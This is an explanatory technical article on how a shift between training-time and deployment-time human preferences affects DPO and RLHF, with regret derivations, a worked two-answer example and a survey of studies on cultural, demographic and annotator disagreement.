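# Preference shift between training and deployment, and what it does to preference optimisation

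## What preference optimisation fits, and what preference shift is

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models. Developers collect prompts, two answers to each prompt, and a judgement of which answer is better, then adjust the model until it favours the kind of answer the judges preferred. The judges may be people or other models used in their place. Preference shift occurs when the people who later use the model would judge the same answers differently.

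Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate preference shift with a stressed worker who asks how to cope and stay productive. A comforting answer sympathises, tells the worker they are doing great, and recommends breathing and being kind to oneself. A practical answer recommends putting tasks in order, taking breaks, and talking to the manager if needed. Most of the training population prefers the comforting answer, so the model learns to comfort. When the model is deployed to users who want practical help, the answers that received a high reward in training receive a low one. The training worked as designed, but the two populations rank the same two answers to the same question differently.

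### From labels to a policy

A policy is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). A reward, r(x, y), is a number for how good an answer is according to a given set of preferences. Nobody observes rewards directly. Judges supply choices, and getting from choices to rewards takes a preference model, a rule for the probability that one answer beats another. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

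p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal reward each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this formula from discrete choice theory. In this theory, a judge perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of each choice is exactly a logistic function of the difference in rewards. This derivation describes random variation in one judge's choices, but a formula fitted to a real dataset also has to account for disagreement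 between judges.

Given a reward, the developers want a policy that scores well without straying too far from the model they started with. They look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, over the answers the new policy produces, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The number β sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference.

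This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. As β goes to zero, all the probability collects on the answer with the highest reward, and as β goes to infinity, the policy stays at the reference (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*). Suppose the reference policy gives the stressed worker the comforting and the practical answer equally often, and the comforting answer's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the best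 policy comforts 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become e¹⁰ to one, and it comforts more than 99.99% of the time, even though 27% of the judgements favoured the practical answer.

The older route to this policy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the labels and then searches for a high-reward policy by trial and error. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

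r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Write y_w for the answer that won a comparison and y_l for the one that lost, and define the margin

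m = β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO loss is −log σ(m), averaged over the recorded pairs. Each training step raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers, with most weight on the pairs the current policy orders wrongly. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) calls DPO "now a standard objective" for training on a fixed set of comparisons.

If many judges label the same pair and a share s of them picks the comforting answer, the average DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability of preferring that answer equals s. DPO therefore fits the preferences of the training population only. It translates s into a reward difference and then, through β, into a policy.

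Preference labels also don't determine a unique reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Only changes in the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt therefore count as preference shift. If a population rates every answer one point higher, for example, its preferences have not shifted.

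### Which part of the data changes

Xu and colleagues describe the training data as the product of a simple sampling procedure. Draw a prompt x. Draw two answers independently from some policy, in practice usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Then draw a label c that records which answer won. The probability of a whole record is

P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = μ(x) · π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x) · p(c | x, y₁, y₂)

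Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) use the same decomposition in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* and call its parts the prompt, response and preference distributions. Any of them can differ between training and deployment, and the consequences depend on which one does.

Prompt shift is a change in μ. The questions change, but preferences over the answers to any given question stay the same. A policy can do badly under prompt shift even if everyone agrees on what a good answer is, because training included few questions like the new ones. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mainly addresses this kind of shift. It trains on one collection of preference data and tests on others.

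A change in π₀ means that the answers come from a different source. It is hard to avoid, because a trained policy writes its own answers, which may look unlike anything the judges compared. A version of this problem already arises in the original DPO method, because public preference datasets often contain answers from a model that the developer does not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune the reference policy on the winning answers to narrow the gap between the two models. The robust variant of DPO in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) holds π₀ fixed, on the ground that a fixed dataset also fixes the answer pairs.

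Preference shift is a change in p for the same prompt and the same two answers. Either a different answer wins, or the same one wins by a different margin. A fall from 90% to 60% in favour of comfort is a preference shift, even though most people still prefer comfort. At deployment, users mostly see one answer and leave no label, so p describes how they would choose if asked, which makes the shift hard to notice. It can arise because users and judges come from different regions, demographic groups or periods, or speak different languages.

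Jian and Yang write the training distribution as a weighted mixture of groups, P = Σ α_g P_g, where each group g has its own distribution P_g and a share α_g of the data. Group shift is a change in the shares. Suppose comfort-seekers choose the comforting answer 90% of the time and pragmatists choose it 20% of the time. If 80% of the training data comes from comfort-seekers and the rest from pragmatists, the comforting answer wins 76% of comparisons. If the shares are reversed, it wins 34%. For a policy that has no information about who is asking, the pooled preference has flipped, even though no one has changed their mind.

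Group shift therefore appears as preference shift whenever group membership is hidden, and also as prompt shift if the groups ask different questions. It is still worth naming separately because it is more limited. Any mixture of those two groups gives a value between 20% and 90%, while an unrestricted preference shift could give any value.

### Label noise and over-optimisation

Label noise is mathematically very similar to preference shift. Chowdhury and colleagues model each recorded preference as the true one, flipped with probability ε below one half. If the true probability of preferring comfort is p, the recorded share is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so training and test again differ in the preference part of the distribution. The difference is that the policy is meant to satisfy the true preferences behind the training labels. Chowdhury and colleagues score it on the true reward, so the test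 preferences are the clean ones, and the training labels are a noisy record of them.

The distinction matters in practice because a developer may not be able to tell from the data which case applies. The mixed population above produced a 76% share for comfort. A uniform population in which everybody prefers comfort with probability 90%, and in which 17.5% of labels were recorded backwards, also produces 76%. Correcting the share back up to 90% is sensible for the uniform population, but in the mixed population it erases part of a real minority's opinion. The developer needs to know something about how the labels were produced, which cannot be learned from the comparisons for that pair.

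Random flips with ε below one half also pull every share towards 50% but never past it, so the majority's choice survives. Preference shift doesn't guarantee this, and neither do all real labelling errors. Cho and colleagues list biased model judges and superficial cues such as length or confident wording among the causes of unreliable labels, and these can push many labels in the same direction. They also allow for ties, pairs whose label carries too little information about direction to learn from. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly distinguishes logically inconsistent labels, which it treats as errors, from legitimate disagreement. In its example of disagreement, two annotators rank the same answer higher, but one calls the other answer "normal" and the other calls it "bad". This is milder than the disagreement in the stressed worker example, where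 the two populations rank the answers differently.

Over-optimisation is yet another problem, in which the preferences stay the same but training has learned them imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) isolated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model never changed, so there was no preference shift. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 synthetic comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold reward first rose and later fell.

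DPO can still over-optimise, even though it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell with distance from the reference policy. When β was small, and so held the policy only weakly to the reference, performance peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined. This happens partly because, if each pair has a single label, −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a flexible policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, likewise describe over-optimisation in these methods as drift away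 from the reference policy, with performance worsening as training continues.

More data reduces over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues got higher gold rewards and less decline from larger sets of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference. More comparisons therefore justify moving further from the reference. More data does not correct preference shift, because another million labels from people who like comfort would only estimate the wrong target more precisely.

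Both failures can lead users to like the trained policy's answers less than expected from its training score. One way to tell the failures apart is to show those answers to new judges from the training population. If these judges are also dissatisfied, the learned reward was a poor estimate of their preferences. If they are satisfied but the users are not, the two groups have different preferences.

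Papers often call all of this "distribution shift". Mandal and colleagues mostly mean changed prompts, but they also include the drift of human preferences over time, and they describe earlier work on flipped labels as addressing "shifts in preference model". Kim and colleagues set out to test how methods perform when preferences shift between training and evaluation, but their benchmark flips the training preferences with some probability and evaluates on the clean ones, which is strictly label noise. Jian and Yang use "preference-level shift" for both noisy feedback and genuinely different preferences.

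The usage is loose because robust training, which prepares a policy for the worst data distribution near the one it was trained on, depends only on how far the distribution might move, not on why it moves. But the cause matters a good deal when interpreting the evidence. A method that does well on randomly flipped labels has recovered a preference that most of the labels still supported, whereas in the stressed worker's case most of the labels support the opposite preference.

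## How much reward a policy loses when preferences change

The loss from a preference shift has an exact formula if the developer has unlimited preference data and a policy flexible enough to give the answers any probabilities. The formula follows by algebra from the KL-penalised objective behind DPO. Published proofs cover the central step for a single reward, and the derivation below applies that step to two rewards, one for training and one for deployment.

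### From two rewards to one regret

Let r_train be the reward behind the training labels and r_test the reward of the people who later use the model. We assume that each population's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. This is restrictive because, if a population mixes people with different rewards, its pooled choices among three or more answers usually don't fit any single reward exactly, and DPO learns a compromise.

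With unlimited data, DPO fits the training population's preferences exactly and produces π_train, the best policy for r_train. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO reaches this optimum when the model can represent it.

The second step scores that policy by the users' reward. Under r_test, the penalised objective for one prompt is its maximum, β log Z_test(x), minus a charge for distance from π_test, the best policy for r_test. The shortfall of any policy π is that charge:

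regret of π under r_test = β · KL(π ‖ π_test)

and for the trained policy it is β · KL(π_train ‖ π_test). With many prompts, the regret is the average over the prompts that users ask. Shi and colleagues prove this identity, as do Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, who trace it to a more general result by Brendan O'Donoghue. The identity holds for every policy, including a badly trained one.

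This regret includes a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Users see only the answers, so the average reward without the penalty matters too, and the two measures sometimes give different results.

The third step expresses the regret through the shift itself. Let Δ(x, y) = r_train(x, y) − r_test(x, y), the amount by which training overrates an answer. Each best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), so the ratio π_train/π_test is exp(Δ/β) times a constant. Substituting it into the KL divergence gives

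regret = E[Δ] + β log E[exp(−Δ/β)]

Both averages are over the trained policy's answers, so preference shifts on answers it almost never produces have little effect unless users like those answers so much that exp(−Δ/β) is very large.

### Small shifts and large ones

When Δ is small compared with β, the logarithm expands into a series. The terms in E[Δ] cancel, and what remains to leading order is

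regret ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β)

Halving a small shift therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. This is because the penalised objective is flat around its maximum, so a policy slightly off the users' optimum loses very little.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula with the same variance term. It studies errors in a learned reward, which are algebraically the same as changes in the reward. Its formula has 1/β where the one above has 1/(2β), and it takes the variance under the best policy for some reward between the learned and true rewards. The lemma states the formula as an equality, but it is correct only as an upper bound, because the right-hand side omits a factor between zero and one, which is a half for small shifts.

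For shifts of any size, imagine moving the reward gradually from r_train (t = 0) to r_test (t = 1), and let Var_t be the variance under the best policy at each stage. Then the regret is exactly

regret = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_t(Δ) dt

Let span(Δ) be the largest value of Δ minus the smallest, for the same prompt. A quantity confined to a range of that width has a variance of at most span(Δ)²/4, and the weights (1 − t) integrate to a half. So

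regret ≤ span(Δ)² / (8β)

This upper bound on the regret grows without limit as β goes to zero, even though the regret itself does not. Shi and colleagues bound the regret by the largest error in any reward difference, which for a preference shift is span(Δ) and does not depend on β. The first bound is lower when span(Δ) is less than 8β.

Neither ceiling is useful if Δ is unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme errors are not rare enough to ignore.

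### Reading the shift from preference data

Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can compute differences in Δ from people's choices, even though we don't observe Δ itself. If a share p of a population prefers y₁ to y₂, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) equal the reward gap r(y₁) − r(y₂). So Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₂) is the log-odds in the training population minus the log-odds among the users, and span(Δ) is the largest such difference over all pairs of answers to a prompt.

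The variance has a similar reading. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so for small shifts

regret ≈ (average squared change in log-odds) / (4β)

where the average is over pairs of answers drawn from the trained policy. A developer could estimate this by sampling such pairs and asking both populations to compare them. The estimate needs many judgements per pair when opinion is lopsided, because the log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%. A move from 50% to 60% changes the log-odds by 0.41, while a move from 90% to 99%, which is about the same in percentage points, changes them by 2.40.

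Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the variance nor the span of Δ, so the policy loses no reward. Multiplying every reward by a constant does lose reward, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same. If the users' reward gaps are half as large as the judges', the policy has moved further from the reference than the users' preferences justify. It is the same policy that a developer would get by training on the users' preferences with β halved.

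### Two answers, worked through

A prompt has two possible answers, C1 and C2, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. C1 has reward α and C2 has reward 1 − α, so raising α moves the population from favouring C2 to favouring C1. Training takes place at α = 0.1 with β = 0.5.

The reward gap in training is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in favour of C2, so σ(0.8) = 69% of judgements favour C2. The policy's log-odds are the preference log-odds divided by β, here 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The trained policy therefore writes C2 with probability 0.832 and C1 with probability 0.168. For users with some other α, its average reward is

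0.168 · α + 0.832 · (1 − α) = 0.832 − 0.664 · α

At α = 0.9 the preferences have reversed, and 69% of users favour C1. The trained policy gets a reward of 0.234, while the untrained reference policy gets 0.5 and the best possible policy for these users gets 0.766. Once α passes 0.5, the untrained policy serves users better than the trained one.

The table shows the same policy under intermediate shifts. The last column gives the regret of a second policy, trained on the same preferences with β = 0.1.

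| α among users | Users preferring C2 | Reward, trained policy (β = 0.5) | Reward, best policy for these users (β = 0.5) | Regret (β = 0.5) | Regret (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.633 | 0.576 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.120 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.367 | 0.576 | 0.292 | 0.401 |
| 0.9 | 31% | 0.234 | 0.766 | 0.531 | 0.799 |

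In the row for α = 0.3, the trained policy earns more reward than the "best" policy but has positive regret. Both policies favour C2, as do most of these users, but the trained one favours it more heavily, which raises its average reward. It has regret because the objective also penalises distance from the reference, and a 60% preference doesn't justify the extra distance. Under that objective, the trained policy falls behind the untrained one at α ≈ 0.32, when 59% of users still agree with the training judges. An evaluation that reports only average reward would not detect any of this until α = 0.5.

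At α = 0.2, the small-shift formula gives a regret of 0.0056, close to the exact value of 0.0061, and the ceiling is 0.010. At α = 0.9, the formula gives 0.358 but the exact regret is 0.531, so the formula is no longer reliable. The exact regret is still below the ceiling, which is 0.640.

### What a small β does

With β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the preference log-odds by ten, so it writes C1 in only about one of every 3,000 answers, although 31% of the training judgements favoured C1. If the majority then switches to preferring C1, almost all of the policy's answers are wrong. At α = 0.9, it earns 0.100, while the best policy earns 0.900.

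Lowering β can reduce the regret, even though β is in the denominator of Var(Δ)/(2β). In the table, at α = 0.3, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the regret from 0.026 to 0.002. The variance also depends on β, because a small β concentrates the policy on one answer, and Δ hardly varies when nearly all the answers are the same. As β goes to zero, the regret tends to the users' reward for their own favourite answer minus their reward for the training population's favourite. If the two favourites coincide, this limit is zero, however much the strength of the preference has changed.

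A small β magnifies the loss from a shift that changes which answer people prefer, but it can reduce the loss if the shift changes only how strongly they prefer it. A small β therefore poses little risk to a developer who expects users to agree with the judges but have weaker preferences.

A larger β reduces the reward lost when preferences reverse, but it also lowers the reward when they stay the same. With no shift, the policy with β = 0.5 earns 0.766 and the policy with β = 0.1 earns 0.900, a difference of 0.134. At α = 0.9 the advantage is exactly reversed, and the policy with β = 0.5 earns 0.134 more. Whether the larger β is the better choice depends on how likely a reversal is, and the training data contain no information about that.

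### Straight lines and convex curves

The example uses a linear mixture of two rewards, r_α = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂. Xu and colleagues use the same construction to simulate preference shift, training at α = 0.1 and testing at other values. Under such a mixture, the average reward of a fixed policy is

α · E[r₁] + (1 − α) · E[r₂]

with both averages over the policy's own answers. Neither average depends on α, so the policy's reward is a straight line in α. This is true of any policy, however its developers trained it.

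A policy's line in a plot of reward against α is therefore determined by two numbers, its average r₁ and its average r₂, however many values of α the plot covers. The lines are straight, so any two policies' lines cross at most once unless they coincide. A flat line means that the policy's two averages are equal, but they may be both high or both mediocre. If a measured line is not straight, the cause is sampling noise or a reward that is not a linear mixture.

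Xu and colleagues also test a geometric mixture, r₁^α · r₂^(1−α). Each answer's reward is then an exponential function of α, so the average reward of a fixed policy is convex in α instead of linear.

The regularised regret behaves differently even under a linear mixture, where it is convex in α. It is the best achievable score, β log Z_α, minus the trained policy's score. The trained policy's score is linear in α, because its expected reward is linear and its KL penalty is fixed. The best achievable score is β times the logarithm of a sum of exponentials whose exponents are linear in α, so it is convex, and subtracting a linear function keeps it convex. The regret is zero at the training value of α and gets steeper, or at least no flatter, as α moves away in either direction.

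In the example, a shift from α = 0.1 to 0.5 produces a regret of 0.120, and a further shift to 0.9 adds 0.411. Because regret is convex, uncertainty about α also raises expected regret. If users are equally likely to be at α = 0.1 or α = 0.9, the expected regret is 0.266, more than twice the regret at the midpoint. The expected average reward is 0.5 in both cases because average reward is linear in α.

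### Limited data

Real training sets are finite, so the trained policy misses π_train. Call its implied reward r̂. The regret identity still holds for this policy, with Δ replaced by r̂ − r_test, and that difference splits into two parts:

r̂ − r_test = (r̂ − r_train) + (r_train − r_test) = e + Δ

where e is the estimation error. For small errors and shifts, the regret is about

[Var(e) + Var(Δ) + 2 Cov(e, Δ)] / (2β)

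More data from the training population shrinks e. Xu and colleagues show this for log-linear policies, whose probabilities are determined by a fixed set of features, each with an adjustable weight. With n comparisons, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so Var(e) shrinks roughly as 1/n. Var(Δ) does not depend on n, so a larger dataset does not reduce it.

The covariance term can have either sign. An undertrained policy stays too close to the reference, an error that works against the training reward and therefore helps when preferences reverse. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the reference policy has a regret of 0.145, compared with 0.531 for the fully trained policy. An undertrained model can thus look robust to preference shift only because it is still close to the reference.

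Zhao and colleagues work out how many comparisons the estimation part requires. Earlier analyses needed on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to bring the regret down to ε. Zhao and colleagues need only about 1/(βε) when ε is small, because the regret grows with the square of the reward error rather than with the error itself. Their method fits a reward model, trains an intermediate policy, and then collects fresh comparisons on that policy's answers, so it differs from DPO. It also requires a reference policy that covers the possible answers well, and the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Under a preference shift, this kind of analysis describes how quickly the policy approaches the training optimum, but the users' regret levels off at β · KL(π_train ‖ π_test).

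DPO may approach that optimum slowly. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word answers in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a separate reward model can use this sparsity to reduce its squared error roughly as k log(d)/n, while the error of DPO's implied reward cannot fall faster than about d/n. DPO needs more data because a language model writes one word at a time. To choose the first word well, the policy must account for what the reference policy would probably write next, so it has to learn from all the detail of the reference policy even when the reward is simple. In an experiment with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons about safety and answer quality, separately trained reward models also did better than DPO's implied reward as the number of comparisons fell.

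KL regularisation alone may also be too weak to guard against errors in a reward learned from limited data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding a chi-squared divergence penalty, which rises more sharply than KL when the policy makes an answer far more likely than the reference does. The penalty addresses over-optimisation of the estimated reward, so it targets the estimation error e rather than the preference shift Δ.

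### A policy that cannot express the reward

The assumption of a fully flexible policy also fails in practice. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it cannot represent the policies that correspond to most rewards. The regret identity still measures the distance to the best conceivable policy, but even with unlimited data, DPO may not find the best policy that the model can represent.

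*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO as picking, among the rewards the model can express, the one whose implied preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the model can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which reward DPO picks.

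Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives them equal probability. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. With β = 2 and only those comparisons, the average reward falls from the reference policy's 2 to about 1.88, even though the judges label honestly, the data are unlimited and the users share the judges' preferences. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have lowered θ and improved the policy.

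Changing which answers the judges compare can alter the trained policy and its reward, even if every preference stays the same. If an experiment changes both the preferences and the answer pairs, researchers cannot attribute the whole loss in reward to the change in preferences.

Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate, because it then searches for the best policy that the language model can represent. Shi and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as DPO in these conditions and sometimes better. They tested this on GPT-2 Large, freezing the first half of its layers to restrict the policy and supplying the exact reward. RLHF outperformed an online version of DPO that collects comparisons on the current policy's answers. When they instead used a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy, DPO did better.

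Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each answer in the dataset. The correction absorbs the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so that part no longer distorts θ. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested whether it ranked the better answers higher on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32% relative to the base model, and DPO raised it by 14%. The correction brings the policy closer to the best one for the training reward, but if the users' reward is different, the loss from that difference remains.

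## Where training and deployment preferences differ in practice

Researchers have measured differences in preference between countries, between age groups, between people and AI judges, and in the same people two years apart. These differences appear in almost every dataset, but they are hard to separate from changes in the prompts and from people's inconsistency.

### Countries and demographic groups

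Much of the evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' ranking depended on whose scores were counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of this movement is chance, since the top ten models were hard to tell apart in random samples of 100 participants.

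PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so part of the shift may come from differences in the prompts. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation but could not balance the topics. Even when religious and irreligious participants asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, individuals scored the answers differently.

A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in pairs, again on topics they chose themselves. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55.

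Isolating preference shift requires everyone to judge the same answers to the same prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning and a balance of the two. Preferences varied widely within all five countries, so a user's country only partly predicts what that user wants. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. The models clustered at the secular and individualist end, in a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

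This clustering can hide a preference shift from the developer, even when the labels come from the right users. In 60–80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Judges cannot reveal a preference for an answer they are not shown. When Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models these values from PRISM's original answers, DPO and three other methods all struggled, and all improved once the candidate answers were more varied.

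Groups differ from each other, but people within each group also differ widely. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of gender-related answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, though this includes small differences, such as a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale.

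GlobalOpinionQA, another common benchmark, contains survey questions about world issues and the share of people in each country who chose each option. It measures opinions rather than preferences between a chatbot's answers, but it does show how preference training affects minority views. In an example from *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) about the European Union's response to climate change, a DPO-trained model leaned towards the view that 56% of respondents held. Training on a general preference dataset doesn't seem to help models capture national differences either. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tuned models with DPO and a reinforcement learning method, then asked them to simulate the values of different countries. In most configurations, the balance of accuracy between countries got worse or did not improve.

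Reward models give a more direct test, because they predict what local people chose. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general reward model against the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries outside the US and UK. The model matched 58.55% of these choices on average, and 62.12% after further training on each country's own data. The match rate rose nine points for Mexico but fell two for South Africa. Training on PRISM data from any country would also familiarise the model with PRISM's prompts and short answers, so the average gain of 3.6 points may overstate the effect of national preferences.

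The mismatch also appears to show in models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) recorded activations for chosen and rejected answers. On standard preference datasets, the average activations for the two kinds of answer were up to 40% further apart after fine-tuning and preference training than before. On PRISM, the gap shrank or vanished. They conclude that aligned models struggle to recognise preferences unlike those they learned from. This is plausible, but the main evidence is a plot for one model with a billion parameters. The tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may not be the only cause.

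### Disagreement between annotators

In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators agree about 63% of the time. That figure is compatible with very different populations. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of people favour the more popular answer. It could also mean that everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. DPO would learn quite different policies from these two populations, even though their agreement rates are the same.

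Researchers need repeated judgements from the same person to separate error from stable difference. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The participants then rated and ranked the four conversations, and the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. A good deal of the apparent disagreement between people must therefore come from individuals judging inconsistently.

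This inconsistency can skew aggregate results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent annotators in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgements. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Given enough labels, random flips would have left those majorities intact, so the standard model of label noise understates the problem in these data. But if inconsistent annotators also hold different views on average, removing them discards some real opinions along with the errors.

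Consistency checks also miss annotators who interpret the question differently but answer it consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a retest. The stressed worker's two answers differ in this way, and a developer who saw the disagreement might need clearer instructions for the judges rather than a policy that serves two populations.

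Some differences between annotators are stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators' scores and written explanations, pooled over several items, were distinctive enough to identify who had produced them. This is evidence of lasting habits in labelling tasks with explanations, but it doesn't establish that annotators' preferences between chatbot answers are stable too.

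Noise in the test labels can hide a model's improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, tested reward models on pairs labelled by a single reviewer and on pairs where several reviewers agreed. On the single-reviewer pairs, trained reward models scored about the same as untrained ones. On the agreed pairs, the trained models scored clearly higher, even when their training labels came from single reviewers. Testing on agreed pairs is a sensible way to check whether training worked, but it is poorly suited to detecting preference shift because it leaves out the pairs on which people differ.

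### AI judges in place of people

Developers often replace human judges with language models, which adds another possible mismatch. Kirk and colleagues tested this in *PRISM-X* by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and description of how an AI should behave. GPT-4o read and ranked the four conversations, and its favourite matched the participant's in 40.1% of cases. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own consistency was 68.8%. When GPT-4o also held the conversations in the participant's place, agreement fell to 32.3%.

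Averaged over everybody, the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the human results. An AI judge can thus identify which of four models a population likes best and still predict individual preferences poorly. Some of its errors were also systematic. The simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model they saw as best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time, while the human participants showed only a slight preference for the last position.

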